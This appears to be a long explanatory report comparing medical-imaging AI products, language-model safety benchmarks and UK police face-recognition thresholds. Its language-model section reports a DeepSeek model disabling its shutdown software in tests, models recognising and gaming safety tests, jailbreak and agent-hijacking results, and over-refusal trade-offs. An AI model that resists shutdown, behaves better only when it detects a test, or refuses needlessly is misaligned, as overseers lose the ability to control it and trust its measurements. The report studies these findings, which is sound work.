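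In screening, a false positive does the person little harm, unlike at a stadium with a watchlist, because a grader then checks photographs that already exist. Differences between patient groups in how much disease is missed matter more, and they are not negligible for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi found 91.0 percent of referable disease in white patients and 83.9 percent in Black patients, and Retmarker found 87.6 and 80.3 percent. MONA found 90 percent in people under 30 and 76 percent in people aged 75 or over, whereas DRISTi did worse for the young than for the old.

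These gaps affect which products would pass a minimum, as does the way the minimum is measured. The NHS considers human graders adequate if they find more than 85 percent of referable disease. Six of the eight products meet that standard overall, while MONA (84.2 percent) and Retmarker (83.7 percent) fall just short. If a product must meet it in every ethnic and age group, Remidio and DRISTi fail as well. The software should also pass on to a person any photographs that human graders judged unreadable. If those visits count as cases to find, only EyeArt, Eyecheckup and NEC reach 85 percent.

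In OT's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025), Rudnicka says the systems are "safe for use in the NHS". That seems fair for severe disease when human graders back up the software. The claim is harder to make for all eight systems if the NHS holds software to the standard it sets for people.

### The same products in Tanzania

AI products can rank differently in different patient populations. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a study in *Diabetes Care* that ran four named products on 2,068 photographs of 689 people in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. The study was the first to compare rival commercial products in an African population. Graders from the English screening programme supplied the reference grades. More than half of the participants had referable disease, compared with about one in eight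 in London.

Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.9 percent for OphtAI to 93.7 percent for Remidio. Specificity, the share of people without referable disease whom the software correctly clears, ranged from 70.3 percent for Remidio to 79.0 percent for OphtAI. Three products found all 93 proliferative cases, and the fourth, SELENA+, missed one.

Three of the four products had also taken part in London. The figures below count unreadable photographs as cases to find in both places.

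| Product | Sensitivity, London | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Specificity, London | Specificity, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 75.2 | 89.5 | 86.5 | 76.8 |
| Remidio | 80.3 | 93.7 | 80.9 | 70.3 |
| OphtAI | 83.5 | 83.9 | 74.5 | 79.0 |

OphtAI had the highest sensitivity of the three products in London and the lowest in Tanzania, while its specificity went from lowest to highest. A regulator relying on the London data to find the most sensitive product for Kilimanjaro would therefore have made the wrong choice. The table can't show why the results changed, because the cameras and patients differed and the companies may have supplied different versions or settings. The Tanzanian researchers did not design their study to find the best product, and with 379 referable cases, a gap of two or three points in sensitivity could easily be chance, but the gap of almost ten points between Remidio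 and OphtAI probably isn't.

Accuracy may not decide which product a clinic buys. Remidio's software works offline as standard, and SELENA+ has an offline version, but for MONA and OphtAI offline use is only a possibility, which could rule them out for a clinic without a reliable connection. The products also differ in speed. *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the London test the fastest product needed 13.5 hours to process all the images, while the slowest would have needed 105 days if the researchers hadn't run several copies of it at once.

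### The veterans' study of 2021

Earlier results were much worse. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara et al., 2021) tested seven eye-screening algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images of 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0 to 85.9 percent and specificity from 60.4 to 83.7 percent. On a sample of 735 visits regraded by experts, only one algorithm did about as well as the Veterans Affairs graders on both measures. Another missed a quarter of the cases of proliferative retinopathy, which can lead to severe loss of sight. All seven already had regulatory approval or were in use in clinics, and one had US Food and Drug Administration approval.

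The weakest product in London missed 4 percent of proliferative cases, a much better result than the weakest product's in the veterans' study, but some of the difference comes from the tests. The veterans' health service refers people with any retinopathy, so the study's headline sensitivities include the mild cases that software and people both find hardest. Clinics in Seattle did not routinely widen patients' pupils with drops before taking photographs, and graders there judged 16 percent of visits unreadable, compared with 2.5 percent in Atlanta, where clinics did use drops. These factors don't explain the missed proliferative cases, which the researchers counted only among readable images. Real progress between the studies probably explains part of that difference, and differences in which companies agreed to take part may also contribute.

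### The companies that stayed away

The London researchers invited 25 companies, and 17 did not take part. Fajtl and colleagues report that 18 of the 22 companies first invited, in May 2022, expressed interest, but only nine were still in contact by late September and only five confirmed. Three more joined later. Companies that withdrew gave reasons including that their software could not run offline, that they couldn't deliver it in time, and that they were not confident it would do well on the London images.

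Because of these absences, the study can't identify the weakest product on the market. If the eight products tested were a random draw from the 25, the chance that they included the weakest would be 32 percent. The real chance is probably lower, because a company that expects a poor result has a reason not to take part. Retmarker's 83.7 percent for referable disease therefore shows that at least one certified product is that weak, but others may be much weaker.

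The bias could also affect the middle of the range. Rudnicka and colleagues note that the companies that volunteered may have developed their software on populations like London's. If so, the median of the eight would overstate the typical product's performance.

The 17 absent companies don't necessarily have weak products, though. They include Google and Digital Diagnostics, as well as EyRis, whose SELENA+ had the second-highest sensitivity in Tanzania. For most of the others, buyers have only the companies' own studies, and Fajtl and colleagues say these usually give more optimistic results than independent tests of the same software.

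Anonymity doesn't seem to increase participation. Lee and colleagues promised to hide which algorithm belonged to which company, to encourage companies to take part, but only five of the 23 they invited did. The London study named every participant and got eight of 25. Two studies in different countries are weak evidence, but anonymity also has a serious drawback. The 2021 results show that one product missed a quarter of the proliferative cases, but not which product to avoid. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, compare this to a cancer trial that finds a drug that works and won't reveal its name. The group, several of whom worked on the London study, would admit only companies that agree to be named in the published results, and would also publish the list of everyone invited. They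 accept that this may put some companies off.

The Tanzanian researchers had the same difficulty. They identified 26 systems and tested four, partly because some developers declined or did not reply.

### Chest X-rays

Differences in threshold settings make it hard to tell from the London table how much the products differ in quality. Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026) removed much of this problem in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, a study of software that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis. They ran seven products on the X-rays of 3,901 adults in seven countries who had had a cough for at least two weeks. They set every product to the same sensitivity, so that each found 90 percent of the tuberculosis cases, and then compared specificity.

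The products' specificity ranged from 30.9 percent to 73.5 percent. Out of 1,000 people with a cough but without tuberculosis, the best product (CAD4TB) would send 265 for further tests and the worst 691. A company cannot close this gap by moving its product's threshold, because any gain in specificity would lower its sensitivity. CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR met the minimum target for a tuberculosis triage test of 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity.

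The tuberculosis work also shows how much the lowest score depends on which products are tested. When the team had run only five of the seven products, the lowest specificity was 64.8 percent, nine points below the highest. With all seven, the gap was 43 points, though the highest score hardly changed.

Accuracy varied by country and type of patient. Using a separate threshold for each population reduced the differences, but it did not help enough for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over, or people who had previously had tuberculosis. For these patients, adjusting the threshold is no substitute for better software or another kind of test.

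Sensitivity varies even more among lung cancer products. A study led by Ahmed Maiter of Sheffield Teaching Hospitals, published in *Radiology* in May 2026, compared products from seven manufacturers on the chest X-rays of 5,235 patients. Sensitivity ranged from 20.8 to 77.8 percent, according to Hall (2026) in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*, so the weakest product missed about four in five cancers and the strongest missed fewer than one in four. *Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection* reports that some products found more cancers than radiologists' reports had and others found fewer, but all added false positives. Thresholds could again explain part of the gap in sensitivity, since some of the products that found more cancers also raised far more false alarms.

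The seven products also rarely agreed on which patients looked suspicious, according to EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*. A hospital that replaced one product with another of equal sensitivity could therefore miss the same number of cancers, but in different people. A rule that sets only a sensitivity level would treat the two products as the same.

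## How far apart are language models on safety tests?

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions on subjects as different as chest pain and picking locks, so testers can't score them on a single task the way NIST scores face matching. Safety testers instead write a set of requests, put them to several models and count the unsafe answers. The gap between the best and worst models can be 13 percentage points on one set and more than 90 on another, and the safest model on one set can be the least safe on another.

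### What the tests count

The two basic rates resemble misses and false alarms:

- harmful compliance rate = harmful requests that the model answers ÷ all harmful requests in the test
- needless refusal rate = harmless requests that the model refuses ÷ all harmless requests in the test

Testers also repeat the harmful requests with a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse, and measure how much the compliance rate rises. For models that work as agents, which can send emails or run programs for a user, they check whether an outsider can take control. To detect unfairness, they ask the same question while changing only the language or some detail about the person asking, and compare the answers. This comparison is the counterpart of measuring the demographic differential in face recognition.

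A face matcher is right or wrong about whether two photographs show the same person, but deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgement. Another language model usually makes that decision, following written instructions. An answer can also comply with a harmful request and still be useless to the person who made it.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, found one of the widest gaps between named developers. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared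 with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. On requests about topics such as phishing and malware, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12 percent for the American models, so the models fell into two clusters.

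The US government had a political interest in this result. The announcement quotes the Secretary of Commerce saying "American AI dominates", and a presidential plan had required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. But biased testing alone would be unlikely to produce an 86-point gap, and CAISI's findings on a later Chinese model were less one-sided.

GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, with or without a public jailbreak, and that CAISI could not hijack it with publicly known attacks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, probably because those tasks, unlike the 30 requests, did not state a malicious purpose. A buyer who saw only one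 of these two refusal results would overestimate or underestimate the model's safeguards. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters that their developers add for the public, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded parameters with no filters added. This is the right comparison for a company that wants to host GLM-5.2 itself. CAISI warns that people who use Z.ai's own service may get different results. When CAISI tests what models are capable of, it switches off the American filters. It did so again for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The American scores in such comparisons are therefore for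 versions that the public can't use.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get past the second's. The institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

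A rule requiring unbreakable safeguards would therefore exclude every product. The two systems would score the same on a test that recorded only whether the attack eventually succeeded, but only one would pass a test that gave attackers one hour. A rule about jailbreaks has to state the time allowed to attackers, which works rather like the threshold in face recognition.

Safeguards also vary within a product. The same model can take much longer to break on biology than on other subjects, because some companies add defences against that one danger. UK AISI attributes most of the variation between systems to how much effort companies put into protection. The models' general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A rule that told companies to match "the frontier" would therefore have to specify whether it meant the most capable model or the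 best protected one. UK AISI doesn't name the two systems, so buyers can't tell which they are, just as readers of the veterans' study couldn't identify the eye-screening systems from its anonymous results.

### Seventy-two models and a hospital robot

The academic study *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions, in nine categories, for a robot that looks after patients. Individual models complied with between 6.3 and 98.1 percent of the instructions, and 37 of the 72 complied with more than half.

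Average compliance with the instructions varied widely by developer, from 13.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude models to 28.0 percent for Google's Gemini models, 36.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT models and 80.7 percent for Meta's Llama models. The GPT models also varied widely among themselves, with a standard deviation of 21.1 points compared with 5.9 for Claude, so a hospital could have inferred little about a product's safety from knowing only that it came from OpenAI. All 17 Llama models complied with more than 60 percent of the instructions.

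Models differ much less on plain requests. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), most leading models almost never gave harmful answers to direct requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave them 0.00 percent of the time and Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.33 percent, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale gave them 11.67 percent of the time. The gaps were much larger under jailbreaks. *DeepSight* (2026) scored 14 models on nine severe risks, and their overall averages differed by up to about 13 points. Averaging over many risks tends to narrow the gaps between models, because a model that does badly on one risk often does well on another.

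### Medical advice

Chatbots also give unsafe advice to people who mean no harm. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in three comparisons of medical advice. Within each comparison, every chatbot answered the same questions.

| Chatbot | Lung and breathing questions (150 answers each) | Orthodontic scenarios (40 each) | Bacterial vaginosis questions (61 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.3 | 15.0 | 6.6 |
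| Gemini | 6.0 | 62.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude | – | 20.0 | – |
| Copilot | – | 42.5 | 8.2 |
| Grok | 10.0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 11.5 |
| Doubao | – | – | 14.8 |

The figures come from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* and *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*. Each research team defined "unsafe" differently, so only the order of the results can be compared across columns.

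ChatGPT had the lowest rate in all three columns. In the last column, though, it gave four bad answers against nine for Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference among the five products. They caution that this doesn't show the products are equally safe. Gemini's 62.5 percent comes largely from steering people towards clear aligners (removable plastic braces) too quickly, which it did in 21 of its 25 unsafe orthodontic answers. Its developer might correct that in the next version, which would change the ranking.

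The models' ranking has probably changed before. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites an earlier test by Draelos and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama tied for worst, with 13 percent of their answers unsafe, compared with 5 percent for Claude. The two tests used different questions, which may explain some of the change.

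The largest of these medical comparisons, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. On 1,100 consultation tasks, following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6 percent of cases. The clinical tools did better than the general models. In more than 80 percent of the severe errors, the advice left out something the patient needed.

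### Buying a low score with refusals

On tests that contain only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out. The opposite strategy works on one score in R-Judge, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that asks models to identify dangerous behaviour in records of what agents did. The score is the share of harmless records that a model calls harmless, so a model that calls every record harmless gets full marks, as *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) notes.

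In a hypothetical comparison, model P answers 2 percent of harmful requests and refuses 20 percent of harmless ones, while model Q answers 6 percent and refuses 3 percent. On a test of only harmful requests, P is three times as safe as Q. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests P answers two harmful ones and Q answers six, but P refuses 19,980 harmless requests and Q refuses 2,997. Choosing P over Q prevents four harmful answers but causes about 17,000 more needless refusals, or more than 4,000 for each harmful answer prevented.

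This trade may be good if the four answers would have helped someone make a weapon, but it is very bad if they would have been rude poems. In practice P would refuse fewer people than the test suggests, because testers usually pick harmless requests that look dangerous, and most everyday requests don't. A rule that capped only harmful answers would still favour P, however minor the harm.

Refusal rates also vary by subject. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts requests into 14 categories of harm and finds that models refuse requests for specialised advice least often, 47 percent of the time. It isn't obvious whether that is too low or too high, since much of this advice would be useful to the person asking. A cautious model can also do harm if medical harm comes mostly from what the advice leaves out.

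### One model, several behaviours

A model's safety score depends on the instructions a company gives it. The Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, released in October 2026, behaves as an agent. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that when the model was warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests. This fell to 2 percent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Two companies using this model could therefore get rates that differ almost twentyfold because one of them added a sentence to its instructions. A rule has to specify whether the developer or the company that writes the instructions is responsible for the result.

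A model can also behave differently depending on the user's language. NIST reports that CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, to be highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A test in only one language would miss this difference between groups of users.

A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without telling anyone, whereas a police force's face matcher stays the same until the force installs an update. Fangcun ran its tests through DeepSeek's public service from 4 to 25 October, and DeepSeek released the version in question on the 17th, so the tests presumably covered more than one version. Fangcun found that version safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one on blackmail.

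Some models also appear to recognise tests. Fangcun warns that the DeepSeek model often did, so its ordinary behaviour may differ. Constantin (2026) reports the same of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow (2026) writes in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them almost as often as American models do. Unlike the face matchers NIST tests, a language model may behave better when it recognises a test. If it does, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour is too low, and the error is larger for the models that are best at recognising tests.

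Many models have no published safety score. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately. Developers that do publish results choose which tests to use. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old on the capability tests DeepSeek chose, but CAISI (2026), which had fixed its list of tests beforehand, found it level with an American model about eight months old.

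### Does a ranking survive a second test?

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked the same 12 models on four safety benchmarks. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two benchmarks and the safest on a third. Overall agreement between the rankings, measured with Kendall's W, was 0.10. Kendall's W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 when four rankings are random, so a model's place on one benchmark did not help predict its place on the others.

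Chance explains some of the disagreement between benchmarks. Most used only 50 tasks per model, so a measured rate of 40 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. But the benchmarks also test different things. Some check whether an agent carries out a user's harmful request, and others whether an outsider can turn it against the user. *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranked models on a mixture of fixed tests and again on newly generated hostile requests. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.04, but it rose to 0.85 when the comparison included only the fixed tests that also measured refusal of hostile requests. Rankings can therefore hold up across tests of the same kind of harm, but a rule about "the safest model" that doesn't name a harm could refer to different models depending on the test.

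Larger comparisons also find that models rank differently depending on the safety test. *DeepSight* found that no model led on more than two of the nine risks it tested. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks, finds that tests of the same ability rank models in much the same order, while tests of the same safety concept often don't. The paper doesn't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, because a concept such as safety may have many parts.

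Testing only a few models can also suggest patterns that aren't there. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, two kinds of safety seemed to trade off across the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters less for how models rank. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), a judge scored the same answers from six models under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. On average, switching from one wording to another changed the order of fewer than one of the 15 possible pairs of models. DeepSeek's model almost always ranked least safe and MiniMax's safest, while Anthropic's Sonnet, a GPT model and two Chinese models traded places in the middle. MiniMax is also Chinese, so the split between American and Chinese models in CAISI's 2025 test doesn't hold everywhere.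 The scores varied more than the order. For requests about copyrighted text, the share of answers judged harmful moved by 39.6 points depending on the wording, which would decide whether a model passed almost any fixed minimum.

A model's safety ranking also depends on which models it is compared with. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested five open-weight models in seven areas of harm and found that their ranking was fairly stable across areas, with an average correlation of 0.68. Llama 3.3 was the safest of the five, but Llama was the worst family in the hospital robot test, which included Claude, Gemini and GPT.

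Repeating a test changes many individual answers but changes the totals less. Models choose their words partly at random, and *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single run misclassifies 7.6 percent of requests and that ten or more runs give 98 percent reliability. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, 1.0 to 4.3 percent of verdicts flipped between runs even with the randomness switched off, and the flips nearly cancelled out. An inspector who tries to reproduce one harmful answer may fail but will probably measure about the same overall rate.

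Models in the middle of a safety ranking move the most when the test setup changes. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different combinations of benchmark and scoring method, and the three least stable were all models adapted for finance or medicine. WiroAI-Finance moved across nine places and the medical model Meditron3 across six. A bank or hospital can learn less from the published rank of an adapted model like these than from the rank of a model at either end of the list.

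## Why is the system in use often not the best one available?

Even an institution that picks a good vendor can end up with an old version of the software or a poorly chosen setting. The UK Police National Database is an unusually well-documented example because the national measurement laboratory tested the exact version in use and journalists found out what the police had done about an earlier warning.

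### A 2020 algorithm in 2025

The database pools intelligence from every UK police force and holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, software compares it with those photographs and lists the most similar faces. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test. A trained operator looks through the results and passes any match to an investigator, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting.

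Cognitec makes the software. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, upgraded it in 2021, and the version it was running in 2025, 5.5, dates from 2020. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that tests in 2022 found the upgrade returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men. The Home Office had installed a fairly new product that was much better than the old one, then kept using it while Cognitec moved on to 5.9.

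Cognitec's marketing manager said that later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A vendor has an interest in saying so, but NIST's records are consistent with this. Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, its worst group, fell from 1.9 percent in a 2018 entry to 0.5 percent in a 2024 entry. Neither entry is the police version, so the gain from version 5.5 to 5.9 could be larger or smaller.

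The same laboratory had tested another algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, for the London and South Wales police forces in 2023. Parliament's science office, POST, says this analysis showed no difference in performance between population groups.

### One product at five settings

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets), because the testers needed people whose identity was certain. They added one custody-style picture of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people. Then they searched the collection with the volunteers' other pictures, such as selfies and phone snaps. The right person was in the collection for 3,513 searches, and the testers had removed that person's picture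 for another 3,914.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but every search then returns somebody. The table shows what happens as the threshold rises. All figures are percentages, and the last five columns are false positive rates.

| Threshold | True matches found | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
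| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Suppose a rule required the software to keep false positives at or below 2 percent and find at least 95 percent of true matches for every group. Version 5.5 would fail at a setting of 0.80 because its false positive rate for Black women is 9.9 percent. It would pass at 0.85, but fail at 0.90 because it finds only 83 percent of true matches for Black men. A police force therefore could not tell whether its software met the rule from a certificate that named the product but not the setting.

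Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 affects some groups more than others. Per 10,000 searches in each group for people who are not in the collection, the higher threshold prevents about 870 false positives for Black women, 490 for Asian men, 40 for Black men and almost none for white men. Per 10,000 searches in each group for people who are in the collection, it misses about 140 more Black women, 180 more white men and 360 more Black men. At 0.90 there are no false positives, but the software still finds people at unequal rates, with 97.9 percent of Asian people found, 91.3 percent of white people and 86.9 percent of Black people.

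Whether a rule limits the ratio or the gap between error rates also matters here. Black people's false positive rate is about four times white people's at a setting of 0.70, ten times at 0.75 and nearly 140 times at 0.80. The gap between the two rates shrinks across the same settings, from 39 percentage points to 21 and then to 5.5. A limit on the ratio would therefore favor 0.70, the setting at which half of all searches with a Black person's picture return a stranger.

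A false positive harms someone in the database who looks like the unidentified person in the search picture, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity. To see who that would be in practice, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match police arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men made up 7 percent of the arrests and 27 percent of the people wrongly returned at the top of the list. White men made up 69 percent of the arrests and 29 percent of the people wrongly returned. These shares would differ in the real database, which is not evenly split between groups.

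The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test collection. If false positives grow in proportion, a rate of 0.2 percent in the laboratory could become about 20 percent in use. This estimate is rough because the laboratory did not test at that scale, but it suggests that the system performs worse in use than the 0.85 row indicates.

### The threshold goes up and comes down again

Police chiefs learned of the problem more than a year before the public did. In September 2024 an earlier review by the laboratory found that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained, and the council reversed the order the following month. Wilding and Boffey, who saw the council's documents, report that the higher threshold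 had cut the share of searches producing a potential match from 56 to 14 percent.

The council accepts in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but it also cites a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and the forces' complaint that a once useful tactic now returned little of value. The official view is that a list of faces is intelligence, not evidence. Two people check every match before anyone acts on it, so a wrong face on the list should take up some of an officer's time without affecting the person in the photograph. But a missed match may leave a violent offender unidentified.

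Pete Fussey, a professor who reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, questioned whether the technology is useful only to people willing to accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and said wrong matches also divert police resources.

Much of this disagreement depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which the 56 and 14 percent figures don't show because they count all potential matches, right or wrong. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the true match rate by only 1.6 percentage points, so with pictures of that quality nearly all the lost leads would have been wrong. Police pictures are worse, and a blurred still scores lower against a custody photograph of the same person, so a higher threshold would also remove some correct matches. The laboratory itself says the threshold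 may need tuning to image quality.

Figures from Scotland support the sceptics. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches of the Police National Database and a database of child abuse images, or about 2 percent. If forces elsewhere have a similar rate, then of the 42 candidate lists that the higher threshold removed per 100 searches, no more than about two would have led to a confirmed match. The true rate could be higher if officers fail to record successes, but it would have to be many times higher for most of the lost leads to have been good ones.

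The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, at the police's setting the software found the right person in over 99 percent of searches where that person was in the collection. The laboratory measured 97.4 percent at a threshold of 0.85, so the police setting was probably about 0.80 or lower.

The police and the Home Office had not told the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with both. Without that information, the ICO could not have enforced a strict or a lax standard.

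### A pass mark that a small test can meet

The laboratory considers a system "equitable" if the groups' results do not differ, if they differ by an amount that is not statistically significant, or if the difference is inconsequential for the people affected. A difference is statistically significant at the usual level if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time when the groups' true rates were equal. The second criterion is troublesome because a result that isn't significant may mean either that the groups are equal or that the testers had too few people to tell.

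The usual check divides the difference between two rates by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary from one test to the next:

z = (rate 1 − rate 2) ÷ √(standard error 1² + standard error 2²)

At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory measured a false positive rate of 3.8 percent for women (standard error 0.9) and 1.5 percent for men (standard error 0.5). The gap is 2.3 points with a standard error of 1.03, which gives a z of 2.2. A difference is significant if z is above about 1.96, so the system fails.

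Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people tested. The next table uses the same rates and varies only the number of people tested. Its last column gives the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the largest true gap that is plausible given the data.

| People tested | Standard error of the gap | z | Verdict under the significance criterion | Largest plausible gap |
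|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.06 | 1.1 | Pass | 6.3 points |
| 200 | 1.46 | 1.6 | Pass | 5.2 points |
| 401 | 1.03 | 2.2 | Fail | 4.3 points |
| 1,600 | 0.51 | 4.5 | Fail | 3.3 points |

The software is equally unfair in every row, but it passes when the testers recruit fewer people. Even the difference between Black women (9.9 percent) and Black men (0.4 percent) would have gone undetected with a quarter of the volunteers, about 15 Black women and 13 Black men, because z falls from 3.6 to 1.8. The laboratory's report acknowledges that a smaller group would have had less power to reveal differences.

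Its own test has too little statistical power at 0.85, where it found the differences in false positives too small to assess as significant. The 1.2 percent rate for Black women amounts to about seven searches, which may have involved only one or two of the 60 women. So at 0.85 the software might treat everyone alike, or it might still wrongly return Black women several times as often as anyone else.

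One argument for the criterion is that some difference appears in any sample, so a rule requiring identical rates would fail a perfectly fair system. The laboratory also published its rates and standard errors, so readers can do these calculations themselves. Problems arise when officials quote the verdict without the rates.

A rule-writer can reverse the burden of proof by setting the largest tolerable gap and requiring the test to rule out anything bigger. With a limit of 4 points, the system would fail the first three tests in the table and pass only the one with 1,600 people. A vendor would then have a reason to pay for a large test. Someone would first have to choose the limit and defend it, and the laboratory's third case also needs a limit if "inconsequential" is to have a definite meaning.

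### The replacement, and a system for live cameras

The Home Office chose the successor, an algorithm from the French company Idemia, in an open competition that took account of how bidders' algorithms performed in the Home Office's test environment. The laboratory then tested the winner. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, the algorithm can search with high accuracy at settings that show no significant demographic variation.

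At a threshold of 0.85, the old software meets the same description for false positives, but this matters only if the police use such a setting. The Home Office says that policing can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy", so the forces that had the old threshold lowered in 2024 could press for the same again. Idemia topped most of NIST's search rankings in August 2026, but the Home Office had selected its version by December 2025, and that version will become outdated, as its predecessor did, unless someone updates it.

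It is unclear whether the Idemia algorithm had replaced the old one by late 2026. The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026 and expected to put the algorithm into service that year. But in November, inspectors from HMICFRS, the police watchdog for England and Wales, described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests they had examined the old one.

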